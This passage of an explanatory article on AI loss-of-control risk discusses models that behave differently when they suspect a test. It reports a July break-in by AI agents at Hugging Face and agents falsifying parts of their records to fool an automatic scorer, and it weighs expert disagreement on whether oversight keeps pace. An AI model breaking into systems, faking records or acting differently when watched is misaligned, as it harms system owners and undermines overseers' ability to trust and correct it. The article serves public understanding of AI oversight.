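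Suspicion could also make tests exaggerate the danger. Claude's break-ins happened partly because the models took a real system for a simulated one. A model might likewise misbehave in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks nothing is real and in 1 per cent otherwise. The tests would now show misbehaviour in 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with only about 1.5 per cent in real use. But if the model came to suspect a test in half of all real cases, the rate in real use would rise to 5.5 per cent, even though nothing else about the model had changed.

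These percentages are made up, and testers can correct for either effect if they know which one is present. For instance, they might compare cases where a model voices suspicion that it is being tested with cases where it doesn't. This works less well if a model can suspect a test without saying so. Here poor prediction leads directly to poor control, because a developer who can't interpret a test result doesn't know which models to hold back.

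Failed control can also make prediction harder. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they examined from the July incident had falsified small parts of those records. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and all the examples the investigators saw were minor tests. But people need accurate records of what earlier systems did to learn to predict later ones. The records were also so long that the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

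### Where experts disagree

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it deserves attention mainly because it would be so severe.

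The report came out in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents in the July break-in showed some of the abilities in question. They worked for days, divided tasks among hundreds of copies and got into systems that professionals defend. But they did not show that they could keep going against people determined to stop them. Hugging Face ended their access within days of the first intrusion, and OpenAI could still isolate the model a week later.

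A sceptic can point out that people corrected every one of these failures and then tightened their safeguards, which is how feedback is supposed to work. Someone more worried can reply that the corrections came days or months late, and that a more capable system would do more in the same time. They disagree largely about whether oversight will improve faster than the systems being overseen. OpenAI found that its monitors were very effective at flagging the July activity once it ran them on the records. But California's complaint, as Boone reports, cites later research by the same company finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.
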